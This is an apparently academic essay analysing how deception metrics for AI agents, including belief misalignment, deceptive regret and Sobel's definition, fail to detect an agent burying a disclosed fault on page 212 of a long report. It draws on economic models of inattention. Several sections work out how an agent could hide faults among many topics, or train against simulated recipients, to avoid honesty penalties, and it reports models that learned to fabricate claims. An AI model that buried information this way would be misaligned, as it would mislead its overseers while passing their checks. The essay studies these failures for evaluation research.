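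The recipient is naive. She assumes that anything the sender states is truthful with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01, a manager who puts the probability of a fault at 0.2 and is then told of one raises it to 0.198 / 0.206, or about 0.96. (The calculations below round this up to 1, as in the release example.) A fact the sender leaves out doesn't change her belief.

The model cannot represent a fact that the sender states where the recipient won't see it. Anyone who encodes the long report has to record the fault as stated, just as they would for the note. If the facts are unrelated, reading true statements can only make a naive recipient of this kind more accurate, so a complete disclosure can never count as deceptive.

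Misalignment is the change in the recipient's total error, divided by the number of messages:

misalignment = (1/*n*) × (‖φ − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖φ − *b*₀‖)

The list φ contains the true facts, *b*₀ represents her beliefs before the sender's first message, and *b*ₙ represents her beliefs after the last of *n* messages. The double bars denote the sum of the gaps between belief and truth over all the facts. A positive score means she ended up further from the truth. Apart from the division by *n*, this is close to the belief version of the 2024 regret.

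Confusingly, the 2025 work also reports a measure called "deceptive regret" and attributes it to the 2024 paper. This measure is the average size of the change in the recipient's beliefs from one message to the next. It doesn't depend on her payoff or on whether her beliefs moved towards the truth.

In one of the paper's own examples, a buyer starts out thinking a house has all five features on a list, when it has only three. An honest seller corrects her, and by the end she is right about all five. Her misalignment is −0.67, which is good, but her deceptive regret is 2 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 2.5, which would make the seller look like a serious deceiver. In the release example, deceptive regret would average 0.04 for the long report on faulty releases and 0.76 for the note, so the agent would look more deceptive when it wrote the note, even though the note is clearer.

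### Who reads page 212?

The formula needs the recipient's beliefs, but in these experiments the recipient was usually a language model talking to another language model. A language model read the dialogue so far and guessed what the recipient believed about each fact. This is reasonable for dialogues that average 10 to 12 turns. But if the message is a 300-page report with the important fact on page 212, the model will probably read that page, and it may wrongly assume that a human recipient did too.

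With one fact and one message, the scores for a faulty release reported in 300 pages are:

- **A simulated recipient that reads everything:** |1 − 1| − |1 − 0.2| = −0.8
- **A manager who misses the page:** |1 − 0.2| − |1 − 0.2| = 0
- **The manager on average:** 0.05 × (−0.8) + 0.95 × 0 = −0.04

(The prompt in the paper asks for beliefs as whole numbers. Her starting belief of 0.2 would then round to 0, and the simulated recipient's score would be −1.)

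The report passes for two separate reasons. The no-message baseline gives the agent credit for any information that gets through, and the simulated recipient notices a sentence that the manager will usually miss. Changing the baseline to the note, as Sobel's definition would, makes it possible to separate these effects:

| Misalignment of the long report on a faulty release | Compared with no message | Compared with the note |
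|---|---|---|
| Simulated recipient that reads everything | −0.8 | 0 |
| Manager, on average | −0.04 | +0.72 |

The measure shows harm only when the evaluator corrects both assumptions. An evaluator who uses a better baseline but keeps the simulated recipient finds no difference between the formats, since that recipient learns of the fault either way. One who studies the manager but keeps the no-message baseline finds that the report helped her slightly.

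The simulated recipient also overstates what the manager learned if she reads the sentence but can't understand it. A language model trained on a lot of material about software might identify the rollback problem as a serious fault, and the evaluator would then wrongly record that she had recognised it too.

One weakness the paper lists is that its misalignment metric can understate deception if the listener is sceptical or resists changing her beliefs. The authors reply that their setup uses a rational listener. A manager who never sees the sentence isn't sceptical, but her beliefs don't change either, so the metric understates deception in her case too. Assuming a rational listener doesn't solve this, because she can respond rationally to everything she notices and still miss the sentence.

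### An omission that scored nothing

The paper offers a charity worker's sales talk as evidence that misalignment detects omissions. The worker never tells a potential donor that the charity has not yet helped 100 children, or that it lacks the team of staff and volunteers the donor imagines. No statement is a lie, so the count of deceptive statements is zero. Misalignment is 0.25, which the paper attributes to the omissions.

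The recorded beliefs don't support that explanation. The donor believed both falsehoods before the conversation and still believed them at the end, so neither contributed to the score. The score came from two changes in belief. The donor came to believe, wrongly, that the charity was new and had high costs, and stopped believing that its next project was a community kitchen. The worker had talked about the kitchen throughout, so the second change looks more like a mistake by the model that was guessing the donor's beliefs.

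The measure therefore gave no weight to omissions that left a false belief in place. The manager's case involves such an omission too, since she already thought the release was probably fine before the report came. Abdulhai's later team could avoid the problem by using the final error alone. On faulty releases, that error would be 0.76 after the long report and 0.04 after the note. But it would also be 0.8 for an agent that had never been asked to report anything, so an evaluator would need another rule for deciding whose ignorance a sender is responsible for.

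Adding up errors creates a further problem for long messages, because all facts count equally. Suppose the manager reads the opening pages and learns four minor facts she had been undecided about. Each reduces her error by 0.5, so the total change is −2. If a false sentence then increased her error about the fault by 0.2, the total would still be −1.8, and the report would count as very informative. A sender can also dilute a bad score by adding harmless messages, because the total is divided by the number of messages.

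The facts in these experiments are independent, which rules out some common ways of misleading people. An appendix describes a seller who truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms. A buyer may infer that it also has many bedrooms and visit a house that doesn't meet her needs. In the opposite case, a seller falsely says that a small house is big, and the buyer correctly infers that it has plenty of bedrooms. The authors left out such connections because including them would have made it hard for human annotators to judge deception reliably.

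### What the human ratings can show

To compare misalignment with human judgement, the 2025 work had 20 annotators rate 60 dialogues, 15 from each of four tasks. The tasks were the house sale, nutrition advice, an appeal for charity, and a negotiation over books, hats and balls. The correlations with the human ratings were:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
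| Count of deceptive statements | 0.672 |
| Count of falsehoods | 0.609 |
| Rating of deceptiveness by a language model | 0.584 |

Misalignment had the highest correlation, but only narrowly. If the 60 dialogues are independent, a rough 95% range for its correlation is 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the figure for deceptive regret. Deceptive regret also did surprisingly well for a measure that doesn't distinguish informing from misleading. Perhaps most large belief changes in this sample were for the worse, in which case the sample could not test the difference between the two measures very well.

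A bigger difficulty in applying these results to the release example is that the annotators were reading short transcripts and looking for deception. If they had the 300-page report instead, those who reached page 212 would find an honest disclosure, and those who stopped at page 40 would find nothing false. Both groups might rate it low for deceptiveness. They would have a reason to object only if they knew about the fault, where the agent had put it, and how the manager reads.

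*ASSERT* doesn't require intention because a transcript doesn't show it. A transcript also doesn't show what the recipient noticed, so an annotator who sees only the text has to guess.

### Scores for different models

The 2025 work scored eight models that were not instructed to deceive, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores mean more misalignment. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are better evidence of how the metric behaves than of how current AI systems behave.

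| Model | House sale | Nutrition | Charity | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
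| Mistral-Instruct | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The "Instruct" models had extra training to follow instructions and behave well. In the Llama family, this training lowered the scores for nutrition and charity but raised them for the house sale. The paper concludes that such training can make models more deceptive when deception helps with the task.

The authors rescaled the scores, which makes them harder to interpret. Raw scores for the house sale generally ran from −1 to 0.5, where 0 means that the buyer's beliefs became neither better nor worse. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a raw score of 0 became about 0.67. Only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reached that level in the house sale. Under this assumption, the other seven models left buyers better informed on average than before, although the authors treat these models' scores as levels of deception.

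Changing the instructions also had surprising effects. In the house sale, telling Mistral-Instruct to be honest raised its score from 0.30 to 0.56, and telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to lie lowered its score from 0.68 to 0.47. The authors suggest that models told to be honest may overcorrect, for instance by adding too many disclaimers. Another possibility is that the simulated buyers and the model guessing their beliefs don't respond to honesty and lies as people would.

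### A recipient who could see through the ruse

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, define regret against a different baseline. They study agents that differ in how many layers deep they can reason about one another, as in "she thinks that I think". A deceiver can reason more deeply than its victim. The victim's regret is the gap between the payoff she expects with her false beliefs and the payoff she would get if she could reason deeply enough to see through the bluff.

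They illustrate this with a game in which a sender repeatedly offers a receiver a share of some money. The receiver rejects low offers from greedy senders to push later offers up, but accepts anything from a sender who seems to make offers at random, since rejecting those achieves nothing. A deeper-thinking sender starts with a generous offer to look random, then cuts its offers sharply and keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

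This baseline fits a recipient who has misjudged the sender's strategy, but the manager already knows how often long reports hide faults from her. Deeper reasoning about the agent wouldn't help her find page 212, and she would still do best to approve whenever she noticed nothing, so her regret would be zero. If seeing through the ruse included finding the page, she would hold every faulty release and get 0 instead of −2.85, so her loss would be 2.85. An evaluator would have to decide whether the imagined recipient has only better judgement or also better information.

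In practice, a victim can't observe what a more sophisticated version of herself would have earned, so Alon and colleagues estimate regret by comparing her actual payoff with the payoff she expected. Over many releases, a manager who knows how much she misses gets about what she expected, so this estimate doesn't detect the long report either. It would detect an agent that exploited an overconfident manager.

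### Training against a simulated recipient

A measure can miss more than it appears to once developers train a model to score well on it. The 2025 work used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns to produce those that earn more reward, to reduce misalignment in the house sale:

| Speaker | Task reward | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.42 |
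| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper describes the drop from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6% reduction in deception without a significant loss of performance. Task reward did fall by about a quarter, though it varied a lot between dialogues. The drop in deception is still a substantial improvement, but the percentage depends on where the rescaled score has its zero. If the rescaling was linear, the raw scores were about −0.27 and −0.84, which means both speakers left the buyer better informed on average.

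For the release example, training depends much more on the recipient model than on the baseline. The manager starts with the same belief whichever format the agent uses, so subtracting that belief does not change which format scores better. If the evaluator measures the manager's own beliefs, the note improves them by 0.72 more than the long report on each faulty release, or 0.144 averaged over all releases. The agent gains 0.08 per release from the long format, so a misalignment penalty with a weight above about 0.56 would make it switch to the note, even though the baseline is silence.

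If the simulated recipient reads everything, both formats score −0.8 on faulty releases, so no penalty weight would make the agent switch. Whether the agent then learns to bury faults depends on where its approvals come from. If the simulated recipient also decides on approvals, the agent gains nothing by burying a fault and will use whichever format is easier to produce. If real managers decide on approvals and the simulation only supplies the beliefs, the agent gains more by burying faults, and doing so doesn't lower its honesty score.

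*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons to worry about simulated recipients. The researchers trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials. A larger model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three arguments. The prosecutors' reward was essentially the change in that probability, so, unlike belief misalignment, it included no comparison with the truth.

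Prosecutors trained against a juror who started out hard to convince went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. They fabricated claims in nearly all trials, compared with 73% for prosecutors trained against a neutral juror. The kind of recipient in the simulation therefore affected what the sender learned. The trained models also fabricated more in the house sale and nutrition tasks. Wei and colleagues took these tasks from the 2025 work but did not use its misalignment metric.

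A judge model instead checked for 11 forms of misconduct, such as false information, threats and misrepresentation. Penalising misconduct cut it by more than half in prosecutors that had a list of acceptable and unacceptable strategies. The penalties worked better on coercion than on distortion, and prosecutors trained with them gained less persuasive power than those trained without them. Such penalties can only apply to conduct that the judge recognises. The 11 forms cover evidence that the sender invents or distorts, but a true sentence buried on page 212 of a disclosure is neither invented nor distorted.

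The fabrications weren't always deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, they became worse at recognising the inventions as training went on. A test of intention might therefore exclude more of these claims, while a measure of the recipient's beliefs would still count their effects.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated recipients with people. Participants discussed a debatable claim with a language model and reported their level of agreement after each message. A judge model rated these conversations 80 out of 100 for human-likeness. Conversations scored about 65 when an ordinary language model took the recipient's place, and 81 when the recipient was a simulation that kept an explicit network of related beliefs. On a different test,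 which compared the simulations' final beliefs with those of particular people, the differences were small.

A crude persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" changed the beliefs of ordinary language-model recipients more than a capable model's arguments did. In one case, repetition raised a simulated recipient's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while real arguments barely changed it. Moore and colleagues warn that training against an unrealistic recipient can favour the wrong strategies.

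The experiment's claims were mostly matters of opinion, and the repeated sentence was the whole message, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to one factual sentence in 300 pages. But it suggests that a language model may give a bare statement more weight than a person would. If so, using a model as the simulated recipient would make the long report seem less deceptive than it would be to a person, even if someone limited how much of it the model could read.

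An evaluator can avoid these problems by asking people. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) measured participants' belief in a conspiracy theory before and after a conversation in which a model argued for or against it. The study had no control group without such a conversation, because in earlier studies people who talked to an AI about something else hardly changed their minds. Afterwards, the researchers told participants if the model had deceived them, and had it correct its false claims.

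The same method would work for software reports. The evaluator could ask managers for the probability of a fault before and after they read a 300-page report on a faulty release. If they read like the manager in the example, about 95 in 100 would give the same answer both times. To find out whether the report's format caused this, the evaluator would still have to compare these managers with readers of the note, as under Sobel's definition.

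## Recipients who choose how much to read

In the release example, the manager notices a fault on page 212 with a fixed probability of 0.05. A real manager has some control over that probability. She can read the whole report or only the first page, depending on what she expects to gain. The agent can therefore argue in its defence that it sent her everything and she decided not to read it. Economists have modelled recipients who make this choice and senders who exploit it, and the models show how far the sender can determine that choice.

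### Why scepticism should force disclosure

An older argument suggests that the manager needs no protection. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. In their setup, a sender knows how good something is and can withhold that information but can't lie about it. In Sobel's formal version, a false statement carries a penalty so large that no sender would make one. The recipient knows that the sender has the information.

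Suppose releases have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the agent wants the manager to think as highly of each release as possible. If the agent never disclosed scores, she would assume 50, so it would disclose any score above 50. She would then take silence to mean a score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so the agent would disclose any score above 25 too. The same reasoning applies at 12.5, and so on down to the worst release. A manager who assumes that any undisclosed score is 0 therefore learns the score of every release.

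Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to a Credulous Audience*, point out that real markets often don't work like this. Before a US labelling law took effect, the salad dressings that stated their fat content were mostly low-fat ones. Once the law required every brand to state it, the fattier dressings lost market share, which shouldn't have happened if shoppers had already assumed that an unlabelled dressing was fatty.

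The argument also assumes that reading takes no time or effort. To punish silence, the manager must be able to tell whether the agent has disclosed a fault. She nearly always can with a one-page note. But if she notices no fault in a 300-page report, either there was none or the agent disclosed one on a page she missed. The long report discloses every fault, so the agent has done everything the argument requires of a sender.

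Scepticism could still work if the manager were sceptical of long reports. Suppose the agent could choose a format separately for each release, after checking for faults, and the manager held every release that came with a long report. The agent would then send the note whether the release was sound or faulty, because even a faulty release would have a 5% chance of approval with the note and none with the long report. This is an equilibrium in which the agent buries nothing, but it can't arise in the release example, because there the agent uses one format for every release.

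### More disclosure when fewer people read

Hirshleifer and colleagues add two kinds of inattention to the classic argument. A fraction α_D of recipients take in what a sender discloses. A fraction α_W notice when a sender has withheld something and draw the right conclusion. Everyone else keeps their original belief. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, senders disclose when their quality is at least

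θ* = (α_D − α_W) / (2α_D − α_W)

and otherwise keep quiet. If 80% of recipients read disclosures and 40% see through silence, the threshold is 1/3, so a third of senders stay silent. If nobody sees through silence, half of them do.

The formula applies when recipients pay more attention to disclosures than to silence. When α_D is no larger than α_W, every sender discloses. A sender who discloses bad news loses reputation only among the people who read it, and so loses less reputation when fewer people read. If 5% of recipients read disclosures and 5% see through silence, every sender discloses, and 95% of recipients learn nothing.

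A complete disclosure is therefore weak evidence that the sender wanted anyone to know, since the sender may simply have expected few readers. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite a study by DellaVigna and Pollet that fits this pattern. Share prices at first responded less to earnings news released on a Friday, then caught up over the following weeks. Firms were also much more likely to release bad news on Fridays than on other weekdays.

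### Measuring attention in bits

These fractions are fixed, but recipients can often decide what to attend to. In *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) describe a theory which assumes that people can't process all the information available but can choose which pieces to process. Sims (2006), in an earlier paper of the same title, argues that this explains why people leave so much free information unused.

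The theory measures attention by mutual information, which is the average reduction in a person's uncertainty. Uncertainty here means entropy. For a fault with probability *p*, it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

and the unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a fair coin toss. Mutual information is the entropy before reading minus the average entropy afterwards. Sims sets an upper limit on it, while other models charge the recipient a price for each bit.

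The manager initially assigns a 0.2 probability to a fault, which amounts to 0.72 bits of uncertainty. If she updates fully by Bayes' rule, the one-page note removes 0.64 bits on average and the long report removes 0.02.

This measures what she learns quite well, but it leaves out the time it takes her to find page 212, which is what makes the long report hard to read. The full truth about the fault carries 0.72 bits of information in either format. If her effort depended only on how many bits she took in, she could attend to the one question that mattered, ignore the rest of the 300 pages without effort, and do as well as with the note.

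Sims makes a related distinction between processing information that is freely available and going out to get it. A drug company's chief executive might approve a clinical trial or step outside to see whether it is raining. Each could produce one bit of information, but the number of bits doesn't measure the money or effort required. Searching a long report is more like these cases, so a model of burial needs to include the effort of the search itself.

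### What reading is worth to the manager

The manager averages 0.20 per release with no information and would average 0.80 if she knew the truth, so she gains 0.60 per release from knowing it. If the time and effort of reading outweigh that gain, she is right not to read.

Suppose each page she reads lowers her payoff by 0.005, and she has to read a report from beginning to end to learn anything. A one-page note is well worth reading. Reading a 300-page report would lower her payoff by 1.5, so she leaves it unread and approves the release. A little over 120 pages is enough to stop her reading. The agent then gets every release approved, and its payoff is 0.90 after the deduction for the long format, compared with 0.80 if she reads a note.

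This weakens the agent's defence. The manager decided not to read, but the agent determined how much effort reading would take, and it could have told her the same thing with an effort of only 0.005. The defence would be stronger against a reader who refused to look at a one-page note.

The 0.6 is the probability of a fault multiplied by the loss she would avoid, or 0.2 × 3. If only 2% of releases were faulty, knowing the truth would be worth 0.06, and 13 pages would be long enough to stop her from reading the report. Rare faults are therefore easier to hide from a rational reader than common ones, provided they do no more damage.

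The definitions give different results for the unread report, much as before. Regret and belief misalignment are both zero, but the report is deceptive under Sobel's definition, with a weight of 0.2, because a note would have raised her probability of a fault from 0.2 to 1. The agent still meets the intention test.

Reading doesn't have to be all or nothing. In Dall'Ara (2024), *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, the recipient chooses an amount of effort, which is the probability that she updates her beliefs. The sender can therefore work on how much attention she pays as well as on what she does with the information. A simple version of this idea reproduces the manager's behaviour. If she notices a fault with probability *e*, and effort costs her (*k*/2) × *e*², her expected payoff is

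0.20 + 0.6*e* − (*k*/2)*e*²

which is highest when *e* = 0.6/*k*. With *k* = 12 she notices 5% of faults, and with *k* at about 0.63 she notices 95%. The two formats could thus produce the noticing rates in the release example simply by making effort more or less expensive.

If only 2% of releases were faulty, her best effort with *k* = 12 would fall from 5% to 0.5%. An evaluator who planted faults in a fifth of the reports and measured how often readers found them could therefore badly overestimate how often they would find faults at work.

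Models of this kind typically assume that people update instantly on any information they attend to, a limit that Wojtowicz (2024) mentions in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*. Under that assumption, a manager who read the sentence about the rollback routine would count as knowing about the fault, even if she didn't understand the sentence.

### Details for the boss, or a summary

Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, ask whether an employee should give the boss "all the details" or an executive summary. Their model has four steps:

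1. The sender commits to a rule that says which message to send in each possible state of the world.
2. The receiver, who knows the rule, decides how closely to attend to the messages.
3. The receiver gets an imperfect impression of the message and decides whether to act, for example by buying a product.
4. The receiver's payoff from acting depends on the state. The sender may share that payoff, want the receiver to act regardless, or something in between.

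Attention costs the receiver an amount proportional to the mutual information between the message *X* and the impression *M*. If *S* is the state, this divides into two parts:

I(*X*; *M*) = I(*S*; *M*) + I(*X*; *M* | *S*)

The first part is what the receiver learns about the state. The second is the effort the receiver spends following variation in the message that is unrelated to the state.

A sender with the same interests as the receiver often does best with simple messages. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel explains that such a sender should give a plain recommendation when the right choice is clear and full information when it isn't, so that the receiver saves attention for the harder cases. A sender who only wants a sale does better with detailed messages, because they lead the receiver into mistakes.

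Roughly, this works because an inattentive buyer's chance of buying rises gradually with the quality the message describes. A buyer can easily learn to reject everything labelled "bad", but with a fine scale of grades will sometimes mistake a product just below the acceptable level for one just above it. The buyer knows the sender is doing this and still makes the mistakes, like the manager who knows how many faults she misses.

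In the release example, the model doesn't support inferring a bad motive from 300 pages of detail. Bloedel and Segal prove that a well-meaning sender should always disclose everything when there are only two possible states. A fault is either there or not, and both of the agent's formats disclose it, so the model gives no reason to prefer one. Bloedel says that, under some other assumptions about the effort attention takes, a sender may gain by complicating a message's language without changing its information, which is much closer to what the agent does.

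Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, consider a sender who wants the recipient to decide well but doesn't care how much effort the reading takes. They show that giving full information is always best only if there is a single issue. With several issues, the sender may do better to leave something out so that the recipient attends to the rest. A rule that treated every omission as deceptive would therefore penalise some senders for helping, such as an agent that left out 40 minor facts so that the manager would see the serious fault.

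### Hiding one topic among forty

*Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) contains the model closest to the release example. A seller wants a buyer to go ahead with a purchase. One aspect of the purchase matters to the buyer and any number of others don't, but she can't tell in advance which one matters. She can study only two of them properly.

The seller's behaviour depends on whether the buyer would buy without further information. If she wouldn't, the seller tries to explain, hoping she will learn something favourable. If she would, information can only change her mind, so the seller would rather not mention the important aspect at all. The agent is in the second position because the manager approves by default. It presumably writes reports only because somebody requires them.

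Persson shows that when the law requires a seller to mention the important aspect, the seller mentions it along with many irrelevant ones, and adds more of these as the cost of each addition falls.

This can be worked out for the agent. Suppose a report covers *n* topics, one of which is the fault, and the manager studies two at random. She finds the fault with probability 2/*n*. If each extra topic costs the agent *q*, its expected payoff is

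0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − 2/*n*) − *q*(*n* − 1)

which is highest when *n* is close to √(0.4/*q*).

| Cost of each extra topic | Topics in the report | Chance that the manager finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 33% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.00025 | 40 | 5% |
| 0.00001 | 200 | 1% |

The third row gives the manager's noticing rate in the release example. The fourth row is a particular concern for AI agents, because a language model can add another page very easily.

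The manager could also check which topics matter before choosing what to study. With 40 topics, this would take about 20 checks on average, and finding the right one would raise her payoff from 0.23 to 0.80. She would therefore give up checking if each check lowered her payoff by more than about 0.028.

Banks seem to have behaved rather like the seller in this model. Persson quotes a Pew Health Group finding that the ten largest US banks' disclosure statements for checking accounts had a median length of 111 pages. None of the banks put the key information about fees on a single page.

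Persson argues that if a short, clear format is required as a remedy, which in the release example would mean the note, a seller can respond by making the product itself more complicated, as when a landlord replaces part of the rent with separate fees for parking, laundry and maintenance. Suppose that, instead of one serious fault, a release can have up to 40 minor defects. Each defect lowers the manager's payoff by 0.1 and is present in a fifth of releases, independently of the others. Before reading, she expects a payoff of 1 − 40 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.20, the same as in the original example. If she studies two defects and finds both present, she still expects 0.04, so she approves. Nothing she could learn about any two defects would change her decision, however clearly the agent described them.

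In this model, she learns about one component at a time. If the agent could print the total cost of the defects, that would be a clearer message, and failing to send it would count against the agent under Sobel's definition.

### The manager who thinks she would have noticed

All these recipients know how much they miss. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2002), in *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, doubt that real investors do. In their model, some investors overlook a piece of public information and don't fully allow for having overlooked it. Hirshleifer and Teoh give two reasons for this assumption: the limits that make people miss information also make it hard for them to correct for missing it, and overconfident people may think they have already considered everything important.

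In one of their examples, JDS Uniphase announced a net income of $160 million on its own "pro forma" measure, which leaves out certain costs. About 1,000 words later, the announcement gave the result under standard accounting rules, a loss of $1.3 billion. Anyone who stopped after the first figure and assumed that such a large loss would be hard to miss would have been badly misled.

If the manager thinks she would notice a fault with probability *d*, then after noticing nothing she puts the probability of a fault at

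*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

where *p* is her starting probability. Suppose she thinks that *d* is 0.8 when it is really 0.05. The table compares her with a manager who knows the true figure. Each approves when her probability of a fault is below 0.25.

| Starting probability of a fault | Knows she notices 5% | Thinks she notices 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Falls to 0.192; approves | Falls to 0.048; approves |
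| 0.3 | Falls to 0.289; holds | Falls to 0.079; approves |

In the first row, both managers would have approved anyway. But when the release is faulty and the overconfident manager misses the sentence, her belief moves 0.152 further from the truth, which now counts as harm under belief misalignment. Her average score on faulty releases is still about +0.10 when the 5% of cases in which she finds the fault are included.

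In the second row, the report changes what she does. With no report, she would hold every release and get 0. With the long report, she approves 95% of the faulty ones and averages −0.155 over all releases. She would be better off with no report, so her regret is positive as well. The agent has an incentive to bury faults here, because it gets 0.885 with the long report and 0.715 with the note.

Before-and-after measures detect burial only when it causes this kind of false reassurance, but a little overconfidence is enough to cause it. If she starts with a probability of 0.2, average misalignment on faulty releases becomes positive once she thinks she notices more than a quarter of faults. If she starts at 0.3, she approves once she thinks she notices more than about 22%.

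The evaluator must also look at faulty releases separately. On sound releases, false confidence moves the overconfident manager closer to the truth, and sound releases outnumber faulty ones four to one when 20% are faulty. Averaged over all releases, her misalignment is about −0.10, which looks like a benefit. An agent that convinced her every release was sound would score even better, at −0.12.

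Whether these scores register a buried fact therefore depends on how much the reader trusts her own reading. An agent could send the same report to two managers who both miss the same sentence, and count as deceiving only the one who trusts her reading. This is reasonable for a measure of false belief but awkward as a rule for senders, because an agent could improve its score by warning the manager that she will probably miss things and then burying the fault as before.

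### When facts compete for one page

Moving the fault to page 1 is an easy solution when it is the only important fact. If there are several, putting one first may push another further back.

Hirshleifer and colleagues model this with two disclosures and recipients who can attend to only one of them. Each disclosure has a salience, *s*, which measures how strongly it attracts attention. If the senders disclose both A and B, the probability that a recipient attends to A is

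0.5 × (1 + *s*_A − *s*_B)

If B's salience is 0.9 higher than A's, recipients attend to B with probability 0.95 and to A with probability 0.05, the same probabilities as for the note and the long report. A sender who controlled both disclosures could therefore bury a fault under a single eye-catching announcement, without adding any pages.

Requiring more disclosure can make this worse. In one of their calculations, forcing more disclosure of both facts made recipients' beliefs less accurate on average when the salience of both disclosures was 0.99, but more accurate when it was 0.1.

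Suppose a release has both a serious fault and a licence problem, and a one-page note must mention one of them first. The manager notices the first item with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.5, independently. Before reading the note, she assigns each problem a probability of 0.2. She approves the release unless she notices the fault, and she signs the licence unless she notices the licence problem. She loses 3 if she misses the fault and 1 if she misses the licence problem.

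| | Fault first | Licence first |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability she gives to the fault | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Average probability she gives to the licence problem | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Average probability she gives to both together | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Average loss | 0.65 | 1.55 |

An evaluator who applied Sobel's definition to each fact separately would find both notes deceptive. Each note is deceptive about the problem it puts second, whether that is the fault or the licence, because the other order would have made that problem clearer. The agent can't avoid deceiving her unless it finds a better way to tell her both.

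Applying the definition to the whole state, meaning the true combination of facts, avoids this. The manager gives the true combination the same probability whichever order a note uses, so neither note is deceptive compared with the other. If the long report buries both facts, she gives the true combination an average probability of 0.0576, a tenth of what she gives it after reading either note, so the report is still deceptive with a weight of 0.1.

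The whole-state test is also easy to get around. It counts a message as deceptive only if the true combination of facts loses at least as large a share of its probability as every false one. Suppose a 300-page report announces a new logo, which nobody cares about, on page 1 and the fault on page 212. The obvious alternative is a clearer report with the fault on page 1 and the logo on page 2, where the manager is slightly less likely to notice it. Compared with that report, the original reduces the probability of the false combination "a fault but no new logo" by a larger share than that of the truth, because it makes the manager more likely to notice the logo. The original therefore passes the test in this comparison.

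Sobel's separate test for damage handles this case, since the fault affects the manager's payoff and the logo doesn't. It also distinguishes the two notes, because her average payoff is 0.90 lower when the licence comes first, so only that order is damaging. But to apply the test, the evaluator has to know what each fact is worth to the reader, and a company lawyer who received the same note might reasonably want the licence first.

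## Recipients who cannot decode what they read

A manager who reads every page of the long report may still approve a faulty release, because she may not realise that the technical sentence on page 212 describes the serious fault. Paying more attention won't help her. The problem is worse for people who receive a model's raw weights, an encrypted file or a correct proof too long to follow, and it was also worse for the human who got exact coordinates in the SmartVault game.

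### Why Shannon information misses the problem

The last section measured attention with mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It measures how much a text reduces the uncertainty of an ideal reader who can carry out any calculation. Suppose the agent encrypts the one-page note and attaches the key. The ideal reader can decrypt the note, so by this measure the encrypted note and its key carry exactly as much information about the fault as the plain note, even though a manager who can't decrypt anything learns nothing from them.

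This follows from a general rule, the data processing inequality. If *X* is a message, *Y* is the fact in question and *t* is any calculation performed on the message, then

I(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

So decrypting, translating or explaining a text can never make it more informative. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show how odd this can be. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games better than any person, learned only from the rules and from playing against itself. The rules and the training method are short, and in principle they determine everything it learned. By Shannon's measure, someone who publishes them has disclosed nearly all of AlphaZero's strategy, although nobody could work it out by reading the rules.

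### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reader with a class of predictors, *V*, that a particular kind of recipient can run. A predictor *f* takes a message, or no message (∅), and returns a probability for each possible answer. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer. That is 0 for complete confidence in the truth, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and more for lower probabilities. Usable information, or *V*-information, is the amount by which the message reduces the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the class can achieve:

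H_V(*Y*) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*[∅](*y*)

H_V(*Y* | *X*) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*)

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

Xu and colleagues require that a recipient can always ignore the message, so usable information is never negative. If *V*, the recipient's set of predictors, contains every possible one, usable information equals mutual information.

With a narrower class of methods, processing a text can create usable information, contrary to the usual rule that processing cannot add information. In Xu and colleagues' example, the message is encrypted and the class contains only methods for handling ordinary language. Decrypting the message increases the usable information from almost none to a good deal.

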